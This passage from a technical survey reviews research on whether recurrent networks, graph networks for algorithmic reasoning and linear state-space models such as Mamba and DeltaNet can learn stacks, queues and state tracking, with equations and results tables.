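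The researchers stopped training when a network recalled 80% of the test strings without error, partly so that they could study its mistakes. Each training pass used 500 random strings, and every network reached 80% within 300 passes. They then tested the networks on every possible string of 1 to 9 bits and averaged the errors over 20 networks. Recall broke down on strings of more than seven bits, although the training data included strings that long.

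On strings of five to seven bits, the stack networks made the most errors on the first bit of the input and the fewest on the last. A gradual loss of information would produce this pattern, because the network has to hold the first bit longest. The queue networks' errors were more like those of people repeating a list from memory, who do best on the first and last items.

Kirov and Frank investigated how the networks stored a string by measuring how similar the hidden states were at different steps as the string arrived. They compared the results with Grüning's equations for a queue and a stack. The queue writes each new bit to a less significant digit, so successive states become increasingly alike. The stack always writes to the first digit, so the similarity stays roughly even. The measured pattern correlated at 0.987 with the queue equations and 0.942 with the stack equations. The correlation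 was only 0.418 for their alternative queue, which reads with a pointer.

These results support the fractal layout, in which the possible strings form a branching tree and each new bit selects a branch. Grüning used his own analysis of what such networks learn to explain why queue-like languages are harder for them. He later directly analysed networks with only five hidden units, while Kirov and Frank's method works for larger ones.

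Recall also seemed to use up the stored string, as popping does. In one test, queue networks recalled strings that differed in their first three bits but all ended in 111. The average correlation between the networks' states for different strings rose from 0.62 at the start of recall to 0.83 at the fourth step, when the differing bits had already been recalled. If the networks had only moved a pointer along an unchanged string, their states would still have reflected those bits. In stack networks, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

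Networks that learned both tasks appeared to store the string twice, once as a stack and once as a queue. Predictions from equations with two separate stores had a correlation of 0.978 with the measured similarities, compared with 0.699 for a single store with two pointers. When these networks had to recall a string in one direction and then again in the other, which they had never done in training, the second recall was worse than the first but usually better than chance. A statistical model based on the first recall predicted most of the extra errors from the additional time, which is consistent with small inaccuracies building up at every step.

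The match with the equations is close, but it was measured as average similarities over short strings in partly trained networks, so it does not show that the networks followed the equations exactly. None of the tests used strings longer than those in training. The networks' small size may also have favoured this layout, because with 20 units the more robust construction of Hewitt and colleagues can store only five bits.

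### Training without a long gradient path

Removing the long gradient path between a push and its pop is one way to judge how much vanishing gradients matter. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a method that does this with two transformers. One reads the sequence up to a given point and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. The other predicts the rest of the sequence from that memory and the later inputs. The RNN learns only to produce the next memory from the current memory and the next symbol, so no gradient passes through a long chain of updates. In a short second phase, the RNN runs on its own memories and learns to correct its errors.

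The researchers compared this method with backpropagation through time on several artificial tasks, including these:

| Purpose | Task | What they varied |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient stability | Recall the symbol that followed a marker | Sequence length and random errors in the answers |
| Memory capacity | Return a string in reverse order | Sequence length and memory size |
| Stack operations | Return the top item at each pop | Sequence length and maximum depth |

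The new method did better than backpropagation through time in every setting of every task. Networks trained with backpropagation through time had trouble with longer sequences even when they had to remember only one symbol, and they did not make full use of their memory on the reversal task. With the new method, sequence length made little difference. Since both methods trained the same kind of RNN, these results suggest that the training signal is the main obstacle to learning a stack at the lengths used in training.

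Measurements of the gradients support this interpretation. On the recall task, backpropagation through time produced gradients that vanished or exploded, depending on the starting weights, while the new method's gradients did not depend on the distance. The researchers also measured the average growth rate of the product of derivatives in trained networks. The product shrank in most networks trained with backpropagation through time and stayed roughly constant in those trained with the new method.

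The comparison does not completely isolate the gradient's effect, because the transformer also gives the RNN a target memory at every step, which is far more information than the correct outputs alone provide. A further test on the recall task partly addresses this. When the RNN's errors could not influence the transformer, the method worked only if the second transformer predicted far enough ahead to reach the answer. Target memories were therefore not enough unless the training signal connected the symbol with its later use.

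It is also unclear how far the results apply to the networks in earlier experiments. The RNN in these tasks used several transformer layers for each update. On stories and images, the new method failed to train ordinary stacked GRUs and LSTMs, or a transformer-based RNN with a single layer. A simple RNN's update is also very simple, so it might not be able to learn from such a teacher.

Small errors remained a problem even when the gradient path was short. After the first phase, an RNN trained on children's stories predicted each memory well from a correct previous one. When it ran on its own memories, its errors built up, and its test loss was 2.5. The second phase reduced the loss to 0.5 in 300 training steps, compared with 150,000 steps in the first phase. The errors were easy to correct here, but predicting stories does not require an exact stack, in which each pop would magnify them.

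When the researchers limited the memory to two numbers, the transformer also arranged the strings for the reversal task in a fractal layout, a branching tree. This suggests the layout is a natural way to fit many strings into a few numbers, whatever the training method.

On the stack task, the RNN was less accurate than its transformer teacher at the training lengths but much more accurate on longer sequences. The researchers attribute this to the RNN updating a fixed set of states. However, the task had a maximum depth, so a finite automaton could solve it. Even with the better training signal, a stack that works only at the depths seen in training fits the training data as well as one that works at any depth, so the loss does not favour the general one.

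## Stacks and queues in neural algorithmic reasoning

Neural algorithmic reasoning trains neural networks to execute classical algorithms step by step. Some of these algorithms rely on a stack or a queue, so they test much the same behaviour as reversing and copying strings. But the training data usually includes the algorithm's intermediate states, and the networks' memory grows with the size of the input.

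### How a network executes an algorithm

The input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. A list of numbers can also be a graph, with one node for each number. Every node v has a vector z_v, and at each step it receives messages from its neighbours:

message from u to v = M(z_u, z_v, e_uv)

new z_v = U(z_v, all messages to v combined)

M and U are small neural networks, and e_uv is a vector describing the edge. The graph network usually combines messages by taking the largest value of each entry across them, so their order doesn't matter. M and U use the same weights for every node and step, so a graph network is also recurrent, but its state consists of one vector per node.

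The network performs one round of messages for each step of the algorithm. In training, it usually has to predict the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. For insertion sort, the hints include the current order of the numbers and the positions the algorithm is comparing. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) gives the common training loss as the error in the final answer plus the errors in the hints at every step. A network that learns the correct rule for one step can repeat it for as many steps as a larger input needs.

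The standard benchmark is CLRS-30, which Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022. It contains 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Networks train on inputs of up to 16 nodes and are tested on inputs of 64. Triplet-GMPNN, a widely used network from 2022, averages 80.0% over the 30 tasks. A later benchmark, SALSA-CLRS, has test graphs of up to 1,600 nodes.

These scores usually count individual predictions, such as each node's parent in a search. If errors were independent, a network that got 97% of nodes right would solve only about 14% of 64-node graphs without a mistake.

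### Two ways to search five nodes

Suppose node A has edges to B and C, B has an edge to D, and C has an edge to E. Depth-first search follows one path as far as possible, then goes back to the most recent node that still has an unvisited neighbour. Breadth-first search visits the nodes one edge from the start, then those two edges away, and so on. The table shows both searches starting from A and taking neighbours in alphabetical order.

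| Step | Depth-first search | Stack, bottom to top | Breadth-first search | Queue, front to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visit A | A | Enqueue A | A |
| 2 | Visit B | A B | Dequeue A, enqueue B and C | B C |
| 3 | Visit D | A B D | Dequeue B, enqueue D | C D |
| 4 | Return to B | A B | Dequeue C, enqueue E | D E |
| 5 | Return to A | A | Dequeue D | E |
| 6 | Visit C | A C | Dequeue E | empty |
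| 7 | Visit E | A C E | | |

Depth-first search needs a stack because it returns to the most recently found nodes first. Breadth-first search explores nodes in the order it found them, so it uses a queue.

A graph network can do breadth-first search without the queue. In each round, it marks every node that has a neighbour the search has already reached. It reaches B and C in the first round, and D and E in the second. SALSA-CLRS defines a node's parent as its lowest-numbered neighbour among those reached one round earlier, so the order of nodes within the queue does not matter.

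Depth-first search has no such simple parallel rule, because a node's parent can depend on the whole search so far. If the graph also had an edge between C and D, depth-first search would reach C from D before returning to A, so C's parent would be D instead of A. In breadth-first search, the extra edge would not change any parent.

### Enough memory, but the wrong rule

The counting argument for a plain RNN's limits does not apply in the same way to a graph network, whose state grows with the number of nodes. With 128 numbers per node, the state has 2,048 numbers for a graph of 16 nodes and 131,072 for a graph of 1,024 nodes.

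The graph can also store the stack for depth-first search. Each node is on the stack at most once, so it only needs to store a pointer to the node beneath it. When the search is at D, the pointers lead from D to B and from B to A, which is the stack read from the top down. Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković point out in *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) that the hints in CLRS-30 already include such a pointer for every node, along with a colour that shows whether the search has visited it. A network that reproduces these hints can therefore do depth-first search without a separate stack.

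Breadth-first search is one of the clearest examples of how graph networks still fail on larger inputs. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a network on graphs of up to 16 nodes, using 23 random initializations. They tested it on chains of tightly connected groups, with up to 1,024 nodes and an average of 77 steps from the starting node to the farthest one. In six of the 23 runs, the network was exact at first but later marked nodes as reached before the search had got to them. All six networks had nevertheless reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs.

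The errors were caused by the number of neighbours each node has, an input that breadth-first search does not need. Nodes in the test chains had at least 15 neighbours, and only one node in the training graphs had that many. The unusual input gradually moved the hidden state towards "reached". Replacing the count with a typical value removed every error. Clearing the hidden state every four steps repaired five of the six networks, which shows that the state carried the error forward.

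The training data could not reveal the problem because 99% of the training graphs were at most five steps deep. A rule that drifts slowly fits these shallow graphs as well as the correct rule, just as an approximate counter fits short strings. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set eliminated the failures.

The researchers also tried blocking the gradient between steps, so that no error signal passed back through the hidden state. None of the 23 runs then failed in this way, but the difference from six failures is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Blocking the gradient did not prevent this failure in two variants of the network.

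Some standard SALSA-CLRS networks had a similar fault even without the extra input. One of them began marking nodes too early at step 18 or 19 on 199 of 200 graphs with 1,600 nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not determine what in its state caused this.

### A call stack for depth-first search

When a function calls itself, the program saves the current variables on a call stack and restores them when the call returns. Jürß and colleagues added such a stack to a graph network. At each step, the network predicts whether to push, pop or leave the stack unchanged, and the model carries out the predicted action in full instead of blending it with the alternatives. The vector on top of the stack becomes part of the network's next input.

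In one of the two designs tested, the network combines the vectors of all nodes into one vector and pushes it onto a single stack. In the other, every node has its own stack, and the network pushes to or pops from all of them at the same time.

Jürß and colleagues also changed the training data so that the network would need the stack. They replaced the pointers at every node with information about the current node only, such as its parent. In the five-node example, a network at D is given D's parent, B, but after returning to B it has to recover A from the stack. They removed the hidden state that normally passes from one step to the next, since the network could have used it to store the missing pointers.

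A third change was to record each node's parent in a table as the search reached that node. The original network had to output all the parents at once after the last step, so it had to store them until then.

The training graphs had up to 32 nodes. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over three runs. "New traces" means the changed hints together with the output table.

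| Network | 32 nodes | 96 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Original hints, hidden state, no stack | 99.8 | 53.9 |
| New traces, hidden state, no stack | 100 | 78.7 |
| New traces, no hidden state, no stack | 65.3 | 72.9 |
| New traces, no hidden state, one stack for the graph | 98.0 | 73.0 |
| New traces, hidden state, one stack for the graph | 100 | 82.2 |
| New traces, no hidden state, a stack at every node | 100 | 100 |
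| New traces, hidden state, a stack at every node | 100 | 99.8 |

Without any stack, the new traces raised the score on 96-node graphs by about 25 points. Adding a stack at every node raised it by another 21, so changing the memory helped about as much as changing the task. A single stack for the whole graph made almost no difference at 96 nodes when there was no hidden state. In theory, one stack can hold enough information for the task, but Jürß and colleagues suggest that a network learns more easily when it stores information for each node, because it doesn't also have to learn which node to focus on.

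Without the output table, the network with a single stack scored 25.1% at 96 nodes instead of 73.0%. The score also fell, to 43.9%, when the network never received correct hints in place of its own predictions during training.

Gradients can pass directly through this network's stored vectors, as they can in the stack-equipped RNNs that learned to reverse strings. Unlike those RNNs, this network did not have to discover when to push and pop, because its training data included the correct stack operation at every step.

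### An LSTM inside the graph network

Taking the maximum of the messages discards their order. This is sensible for most graphs, where node numbering is arbitrary, but the order of a list matters. In *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Xu and Veličković (2024) therefore replaced the maximum in Triplet-GMPNN with an LSTM that reads the messages one at a time, in node order. They kept the rest of the design where memory allowed.

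The table compares the two networks on several tasks with test inputs of 64 nodes. The largest gain was on Quickselect, an algorithm that finds, for example, the tenth-smallest number in a list without sorting all of it.

| Task | Triplet-GMPNN | With an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Quickselect | 0.5 | 87.1 |
| Heapsort | 49.1 | 93.1 |
| Bubble sort | 80.5 | 95.8 |
| Binary search | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding nodes whose removal splits a graph | 91.0 | 26.3 |
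| Finding the cheapest order to multiply matrices | 91.7 | 25.1 |
| Average of all 30 tasks | 80.0 | 75.8 |

The LSTM improved performance on eight of the ten tasks whose input is a list, possibly because an LSTM can count. A number's rank in a list depends on how many others are smaller. An LSTM can keep this count as it reads the messages, which is impossible if the network only takes their maximum. Xu and Veličković did not examine whether their network worked this way.

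On graphs, the LSTM has to learn from examples that the order of the messages doesn't matter. Sixteen messages can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, so the training data can include only a tiny fraction of them. Taking the maximum gives the same result for every order without any training.

Some of the losses may have another cause. The LSTM version ran out of memory on four tasks, so Xu and Veličković used a simpler base network for those. The score on finding nodes whose removal splits a graph also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

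This is the closest this research comes to testing an ordinary RNN, but the LSTM does not have to act as a stack or queue. It starts from zero in every round, reads one message from each node, and passes a single vector to the node it serves. The node vectors carry the algorithm's state from one round to the next. The result shows that an LSTM trained to read up to 16 messages can be useful when reading 64, but this task is much easier than returning those messages in order.

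### A priority queue shared by the nodes

A priority queue returns the item with the highest priority. It acts as an ordinary queue if older items have higher priority, and as a stack if newer ones do. Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths uses a priority queue to choose the unfinished node closest to the start.

Jain, Veličković and Liò (2023), in *Neural Priority Queues for Graph Neural Networks (GNNs)*, built a differentiable priority queue for graph networks. As in the stack and queue of Grefenstette and colleagues, each stored vector has a strength that pops reduce. All the nodes share one memory, so several can request the same vector. If their requests exceed its remaining strength, each node gets a share in proportion to its request. For example, if two nodes request 0.5 and 0.3 from a vector with a strength of 0.4, they receive 0.25 and 0.15, and none of the vector's strength remains.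 At each step, the network also pushes one new vector, computed from all the nodes.

Jain and colleagues tested two ways to pop. In max popping, each node requests only the item that best matches its own vector, while in weighted popping it requests a mixture of all the items. They trained networks to run Dijkstra's algorithm on 16-node graphs and tested them on 256-node graphs. The table gives averages over three runs, both for the network with the best validation score and for the network at the end of training.

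| Network | Best validation score | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Max popping | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Weighted popping | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Given the contents of a true priority queue | 75.9 | 85.4 |

Weighted popping worked best, but this is not strong evidence that the network learned to use a priority queue. Jain and colleagues proved that the max popping version can act as a true priority queue, but that version did not improve the network at the end of training. A network given information about every push and pop of a real priority queue also scored lower than weighted popping, by nearly 10 points at the best validation score and by about 1 point at the end of training.

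The results on all of CLRS-30 suggest that the added memory also helps with algorithms that do not use a priority queue. At least one of four versions with the memory beat the network without it on 26 of the 30 tasks. This count favours the memory because it takes the best of four versions on each task. Max popping alone beat the network without added memory on 17 tasks. Jain and colleagues suggest that the memory may also help by preserving earlier states of the graph.

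### Scores in 2026

By 2026, networks with no explicit stack or queue had much higher average scores. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave the encoder, which turns the current hints into vectors, its own round of messages and trained it to reconstruct the hints from those vectors. This raised the average from 83.6% to 87.1%. Hiding some hints and training the encoder to fill them in raised it to 88.4%, although that figure is for the best of five settings.

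On depth-first search, the new encoder raised the score from about 60% to almost 100%. The original network could therefore have failed because it represented the hints poorly, not because it lacked a stack. The hints already contain the stack as a chain of pointers, which is consistent with this explanation.

Scores for depth-first search also depend heavily on the training setup. Xu and Veličković list Triplet-GMPNN at 100%, but Huang and colleagues measured about 60%. Differences in how the studies presented the hints may explain the gap.

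*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) uses a vector for every ordered pair of nodes, so a 64-node graph has 4,096 vectors. The network updates the vector for (i, k) by combining the vectors for (i, j) and (j, k) for every node j. The design follows the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds shortest paths by checking whether a route from i to k through j is shorter than the shortest found so far.

| Network | Average of 30 tasks | Depth-first search | Quickselect |
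|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet-GMPNN | 80.0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Triplet-GMPNN with an LSTM | 75.8 | 100 | 87.1 |
| FloydNet, fixed training set | 90.1 | 100 | 83.7 |
| FloydNet, unlimited training examples | 96.6 | 100 | 80.3 |

The 96.6% average uses the better result for each task from training with or without hints. Removing the hints raised scores on most tasks but lowered the depth-first search score from 100% to 75.1%, the largest drop on any task. The comparison is not exact, because the networks without hints had at least four times as many layers, but it still suggests that the order of a depth-first search is hard to learn from final answers alone.

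More training examples greatly improved results on some tasks, such as a string-matching algorithm on which FloydNet's score rose from 27% to 99%. A shortage of data therefore explains some of the earlier failures on CLRS-30, though probably not those in Delétang and colleagues' string tests.

### Building in exact steps

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, restrict what the network can carry from one step to the next. After every step, the network replaces the vector for each node and edge with one of a fixed set of states, which removes any small error before it can grow.

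They also make each node take its message from a single neighbour. Ordinary attention mixes messages from all neighbours, weighted by their scores, and the mixture becomes less precise as the graph grows. If the correct neighbour scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 neighbours but only 8% among 1,600. If the network always chooses the neighbour with the highest score, the number of neighbours makes no difference.

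Numbers such as road lengths cannot fit into a fixed set of states, so the network stores them separately. It can compare them and select whether to keep, move, add or increment them, but it does not have to learn arithmetic.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network on every state change of several graph algorithms, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. It achieved perfect test scores on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, including on depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. Because the network has a fixed set of states and selects messages exactly, they could also prove that the learned algorithms are correct on graphs of any size. Delétang and colleagues could not show this for their networks from test scores alone.

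Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used a network with no attached stack for depth-first search. They removed the hints about the graph as a whole and described the search through the states of nodes and edges. Jürß and colleagues had done nearly the opposite to make their network depend on a stack. Both approaches worked on larger graphs, so an explicit stack can support depth-first search but isn't necessary for it.

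Exact states do not guarantee that a network learns the right rule. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort, with the result of each comparison supplied as an input. After training on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers correctly, but only when training included an extra signal indicating whether the current number had reached its place. Without that signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even at the training length, although it still received the correct states and numbers at every step.

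They also found that the standard CLRS-30 network for insertion sort did not follow the algorithm. They applied its output layer to the node vectors at intermediate steps, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. Half the lists came out sorted by step 4, although insertion sort itself finished none of them before step 14. The network had learned a shortcut to the answer and largely ignored the hints.

Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, skips training and sets the weights by hand so that each part of the network performs one exact step on an external memory. One example finds the smallest number in any list that fits in the memory. Leon reports that a trained network with external memory learned this task on short lists but did not work reliably on much longer ones.

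### How far the results apply to plain RNNs

The string tests usually give a network feedback only on its outputs, so a failure on longer strings could mean that it had too little information to learn the right steps. The experiments on breadth-first search rule out that explanation in at least one case. The networks matched every intermediate state in training and still failed on larger graphs, even though their memory grew with the input. More capacity and more detailed supervision may therefore not be enough to make a plain RNN generalise, if its hidden state can drift in ways that do not show up in the training data.

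Success on these tasks is much weaker evidence about plain RNNs. A graph network can spread a stack across its nodes, using one pointer for each, whereas a plain RNN has to fit the whole stack into a fixed-size state. Depth-first search also never has the same node on the stack twice, whereas a string can repeat a symbol many times. Most tests also set the graph network's number of steps based on the length of the real algorithm's run.

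Another obstacle to transferring these methods is that their training relies on labels that exist only when someone already knows the algorithm. The exact networks learned from the correct state at every step, and the call-stack network learned from the correct push or pop. Jürß and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train a network to operate its stack without such labels.

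## Linear recurrent networks and state-space models

Language models are using recurrence again, in a form where each new state is a linear function of the old one. Examples include state-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, and networks derived from DeltaNet. These networks train faster than LSTMs and have much larger states, and some can follow a changing situation over thousands of steps. But like older networks, they have difficulty with copying and nested brackets.

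### Why recurrence returned

In a transformer, attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one. Training can process all positions at once, but the computation grows with the square of the text's length. While generating text, the model also has to store vectors for every earlier token. An RNN's memory stays the same size, but each step depends on the previous one, so training cannot process the steps in parallel.

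A linear recurrent layer removes tanh from the update:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

The matrices A_t and B_t are either fixed, as in S4, or depend on the current input, as in Mamba. They never depend on the previous state, and nonlinear functions act only between layers. If b_t stands for B_t x_t, two steps combine as follows:

h_2 = A_2 (A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

Two consecutive steps of a linear recurrence can be merged into a single step of the same form, with one matrix and one vector. A processor can therefore merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge those pairs into fours, and continue until the whole sequence is merged. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 steps, and a second pass recovers the states in between. The method does not work when the update includes tanh, because two steps then no longer reduce to one matrix and one vector.

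*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory used by different layers for a language model with 7 billion parameters. A standard attention layer stores 512 MiB at a length of 32,000 tokens, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recent linear design, stores 1.05 MiB at any length.

That is still a large state by the standards of earlier RNNs. It holds about 553,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits. By the counting argument, this is enough in principle to store more than half a million tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

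### Following a state and storing a sequence

State tracking means following a system with a fixed set of possible states through a sequence of changes. In the shell game, for example, someone repeatedly swaps cups and the player has to say where each one ends up. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so 7 bits are enough to record the current one after any number of swaps, but updating that record correctly is difficult.

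Like state tracking, simulating a stack or queue requires correct updates, but the stored contents can grow with the input. A network can therefore track state well and still be unable to reverse a long string. The two tasks overlap only when the stack or queue has a size limit.

### Why parity needs a negative eigenvalue

The simplest state-tracking task is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare it to a light switch that each 1 flips and each 0 leaves alone. A linear network whose state is a single number can solve it by multiplying the state by −1 for each 1 and by 1 for each 0. If the state starts at 1, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives the states −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final state is negative because the number of 1s is odd.

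Without a negative multiplier, this kind of network fails. Suppose each 1 changes the state from h to ah + b, where a is zero or positive. During a run of 1s, successive states satisfy:

h_(t+1) − h_t = a (h_t − h_(t-1))

Since a is not negative, the state can only keep rising, keep falling or stay still, so it cannot alternate as parity requires. In finite precision, it eventually stops changing or leaves the range of numbers the network can represent, and then it no longer distinguishes runs of odd length from runs of even length.

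For a matrix, the corresponding multipliers are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors pointing in certain directions. A negative eigenvalue also reverses the vector. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in exact arithmetic, linear recurrent networks whose eigenvalues are never negative cannot solve parity. Mamba's eigenvalues normally lie between 0 and 1.

DeltaNet's normally do too, but a small change extends the range. DeltaNet's state is a matrix that stores vectors, called values, under other vectors, called keys. At each step, the old state is multiplied by:

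A_t = I − β k kᵀ

In the transition matrix I − βkkᵀ, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, k is the current key, scaled to length 1, and β is a number the network computes from the input. The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − β. If β is 0, the state stays the same, and if β is 1, the network erases whatever it had stored under k. If β is 2, the network flips the sign of the part of the state that lies along k. The original design limits β to between 0 and 1, so doubling it extends the range of 1 − β from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1.

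In the Olmo Hybrid study, Merrill and colleagues show how this produces a swap. Let k be (1, −1)/√2, and let the state hold the numbers 3 and 7. With β = 1, the update replaces both numbers with their average, 5. With β = 2, it swaps them, giving 7 and 3.

### From swaps to all rearrangements

Negative eigenvalues are not enough for the shell game, because the order of the moves matters. Swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 leaves a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order. Mamba's A_t is diagonal, so it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number, and the order of these multiplications does not change their product.

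Merrill and colleagues made this limit precise in a 2024 paper. They proved that circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute anything S4 and Mamba can, as long as the circuits can widen for longer inputs and the models' numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, and transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps are also limited to this class. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits can also deepen slowly as inputs get longer. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, S4 and Mamba cannot solve this problem for inputs of every length. Simple RNNs can, because the problem needs only a finite automaton.

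They also trained networks on rearrangements and recorded how many layers each architecture needed to exceed 90% accuracy. One layer was enough for an RNN at every length tested, while S4, Mamba and transformers needed more layers as sequences got longer. The same happened on another order-dependent task, which is within TC⁰, so the circuit limit does not explain all the difficulty. A modified S4 whose full matrix depends on the input needed only one layer, like the RNN. They trained and tested the networks at the same lengths, so these results do not measure length generalisation.

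Using a full matrix for every input takes a lot of computation to train. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies several DeltaNet matrices together at each step. With β = 2, each matrix is a reflection that can swap two items, and a product of n reflections can produce any rearrangement of n + 1 items. The computation grows in proportion to n. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, one layer took about 0.006 seconds with one reflection and 0.020 seconds with four.

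The networks trained on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements and were tested on up to 512. To work reliably beyond the training length, single-layer networks needed two reflections per step with three objects and four with five objects. With four objects they needed only two, rather than the expected three. The rearrangements of four objects correspond to the rotations of a cube, and two reflections make a rotation. The trained network seems to have used this shortcut. In one of its heads (units that each have their own state), both β values stayed near 2, and the keys lay almost entirely in a three-dimensional space.

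When their eigenvalues were limited to the range 0 to 1, the networks did not learn these tasks even on sequences of the training length. Siems and colleagues also proved that a two-layer DeltaNet can track three objects using one reflection per step, but the two-layer networks they trained did poorly.

### State tracking far beyond the training lengths

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program:

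| Level | Example of an update | Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values never change | Set x to 4, once | Correct at all test lengths | Correct at all test lengths |
| New constant values | Change x from 4 to 2 | Correct at all test lengths | Correct at all test lengths |
| Values depend on themselves | Add 5 to x, wrapping round at a maximum | Correct at all test lengths | Correct at all test lengths |
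| Values move between variables | Swap x and y | Fails just beyond the training lengths | Works to about 10 times the training lengths |

The networks had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The longest test sequences had 64,000 updates, 250 times the training maximum. Transformers of the same size did not generalise perfectly at any level, and they did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

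The third row is surprising because adding 1 and wrapping round at 2 is the parity task. The paper attributes the result to rounding. Grazzi's proof that parity needs negative eigenvalues assumes exact arithmetic, but the paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet without them that solves parity when its numbers are rounded to multiples of 1/25. Negative eigenvalues are therefore a reliable way to solve parity, but they are not necessary on real hardware.

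Correctly nested brackets of limited depth belong to the second level of the hierarchy. The paper proves that a Gated DeltaNet with fixed precision and no negative eigenvalues can solve every problem at this level, given enough layers. It could therefore run a stack of limited depth in principle, although the benchmark does not test this.

Nonlinear networks may generalise further on some of these tasks. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, kept tanh in the update but replaced the usual vector state with a matrix, as in DeltaNet:

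Z_t = tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_tᵀ)

H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) Z_t

H is the state, W is a fixed matrix, v_t is the value to store under key k_t, and f_t is a gate that depends only on the input. Mishra and colleagues trained four architectures on rearrangements of three objects, using sequences of length 128, and tested them at lengths of up to 512:

| Network | Recurrence | Result |
|---|---|---|
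| M²RNN | Nonlinear | At least 99.5% up to 512 |
| GRU | Nonlinear | At least 99.5% up to 512 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, two reflections | Linear | Near-perfect up to 256, then declines |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | Does not learn the task |

Both linear networks had eigenvalues from −1 to 1. The Gated DeltaNet result is consistent with the previous table because the updates in that table swapped two variables. A swap takes one reflection, while moving three objects in a circle takes two.

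The decline of Gated DeltaProduct may come from small errors that accumulate. A reflection preserves the size of any error in the state, while tanh can push slightly wrong values back towards its limits of −1 and 1. The gate could also contribute by gradually shrinking the state, as a forget gate slightly below 1 does in an LSTM counter. Siems and colleagues' DeltaProduct had no gate in its state-tracking tests, which may be why it declined less on the same task.

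Nonlinear updates did not give the same advantage in storage. On tasks that required finding information in real text, RNNs with nonlinear updates and vector states scored about 20 points below Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Mishra and colleagues attribute this gap to the RNNs' smaller states.

### When some changes are hidden

The permutation tests usually give the network the correct state after every step. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, used a setting closer to ordinary language modelling. Their networks learned by predicting the next token in Python sessions of up to 64 commands, which rearranged five variables and occasionally printed some of the values. A DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, trained from five random starting points, generalised to longer sessions every time, while a transformer did not learn the task.

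One head in the DeltaNet did the tracking. Its β values stayed near 2, and restricting it to non-negative eigenvalues sharply reduced accuracy. The same restriction on any other head in that layer made no difference.

Linear updates have a disadvantage when the network cannot observe every change. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability 0.5 and then prints one of them. Before the print, each arrangement has a probability of 0.5. The printed value rules out one arrangement, leaving 0.5 and 0, and the remaining probability must be scaled back up to 1. The scaling factor depends on the state, so a linear update cannot apply it. Without rescaling, the state halves with each repetition and is about a million times smaller after 20. Siems and colleagues conclude that linear RNNs can be worse than nonlinear ones at this kind of tracking.

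### Better state tracking does not provide a stack

Recent studies of linear recurrence test state tracking far more often than reversal, copying or nested brackets. The DeltaProduct study includes both kinds of task. Siems and colleagues trained networks on parity, on arithmetic modulo 5 (where results wrap round after 4) without brackets, and on the same arithmetic with brackets. Training inputs had 3 to 40 symbols and test inputs had 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is a recent nonlinear version of the LSTM.

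| Network | Eigenvalues | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | n/a | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| sLSTM | n/a | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 0.982 | 0.915 | 0.281 |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections | −1 to 1 | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.342 |

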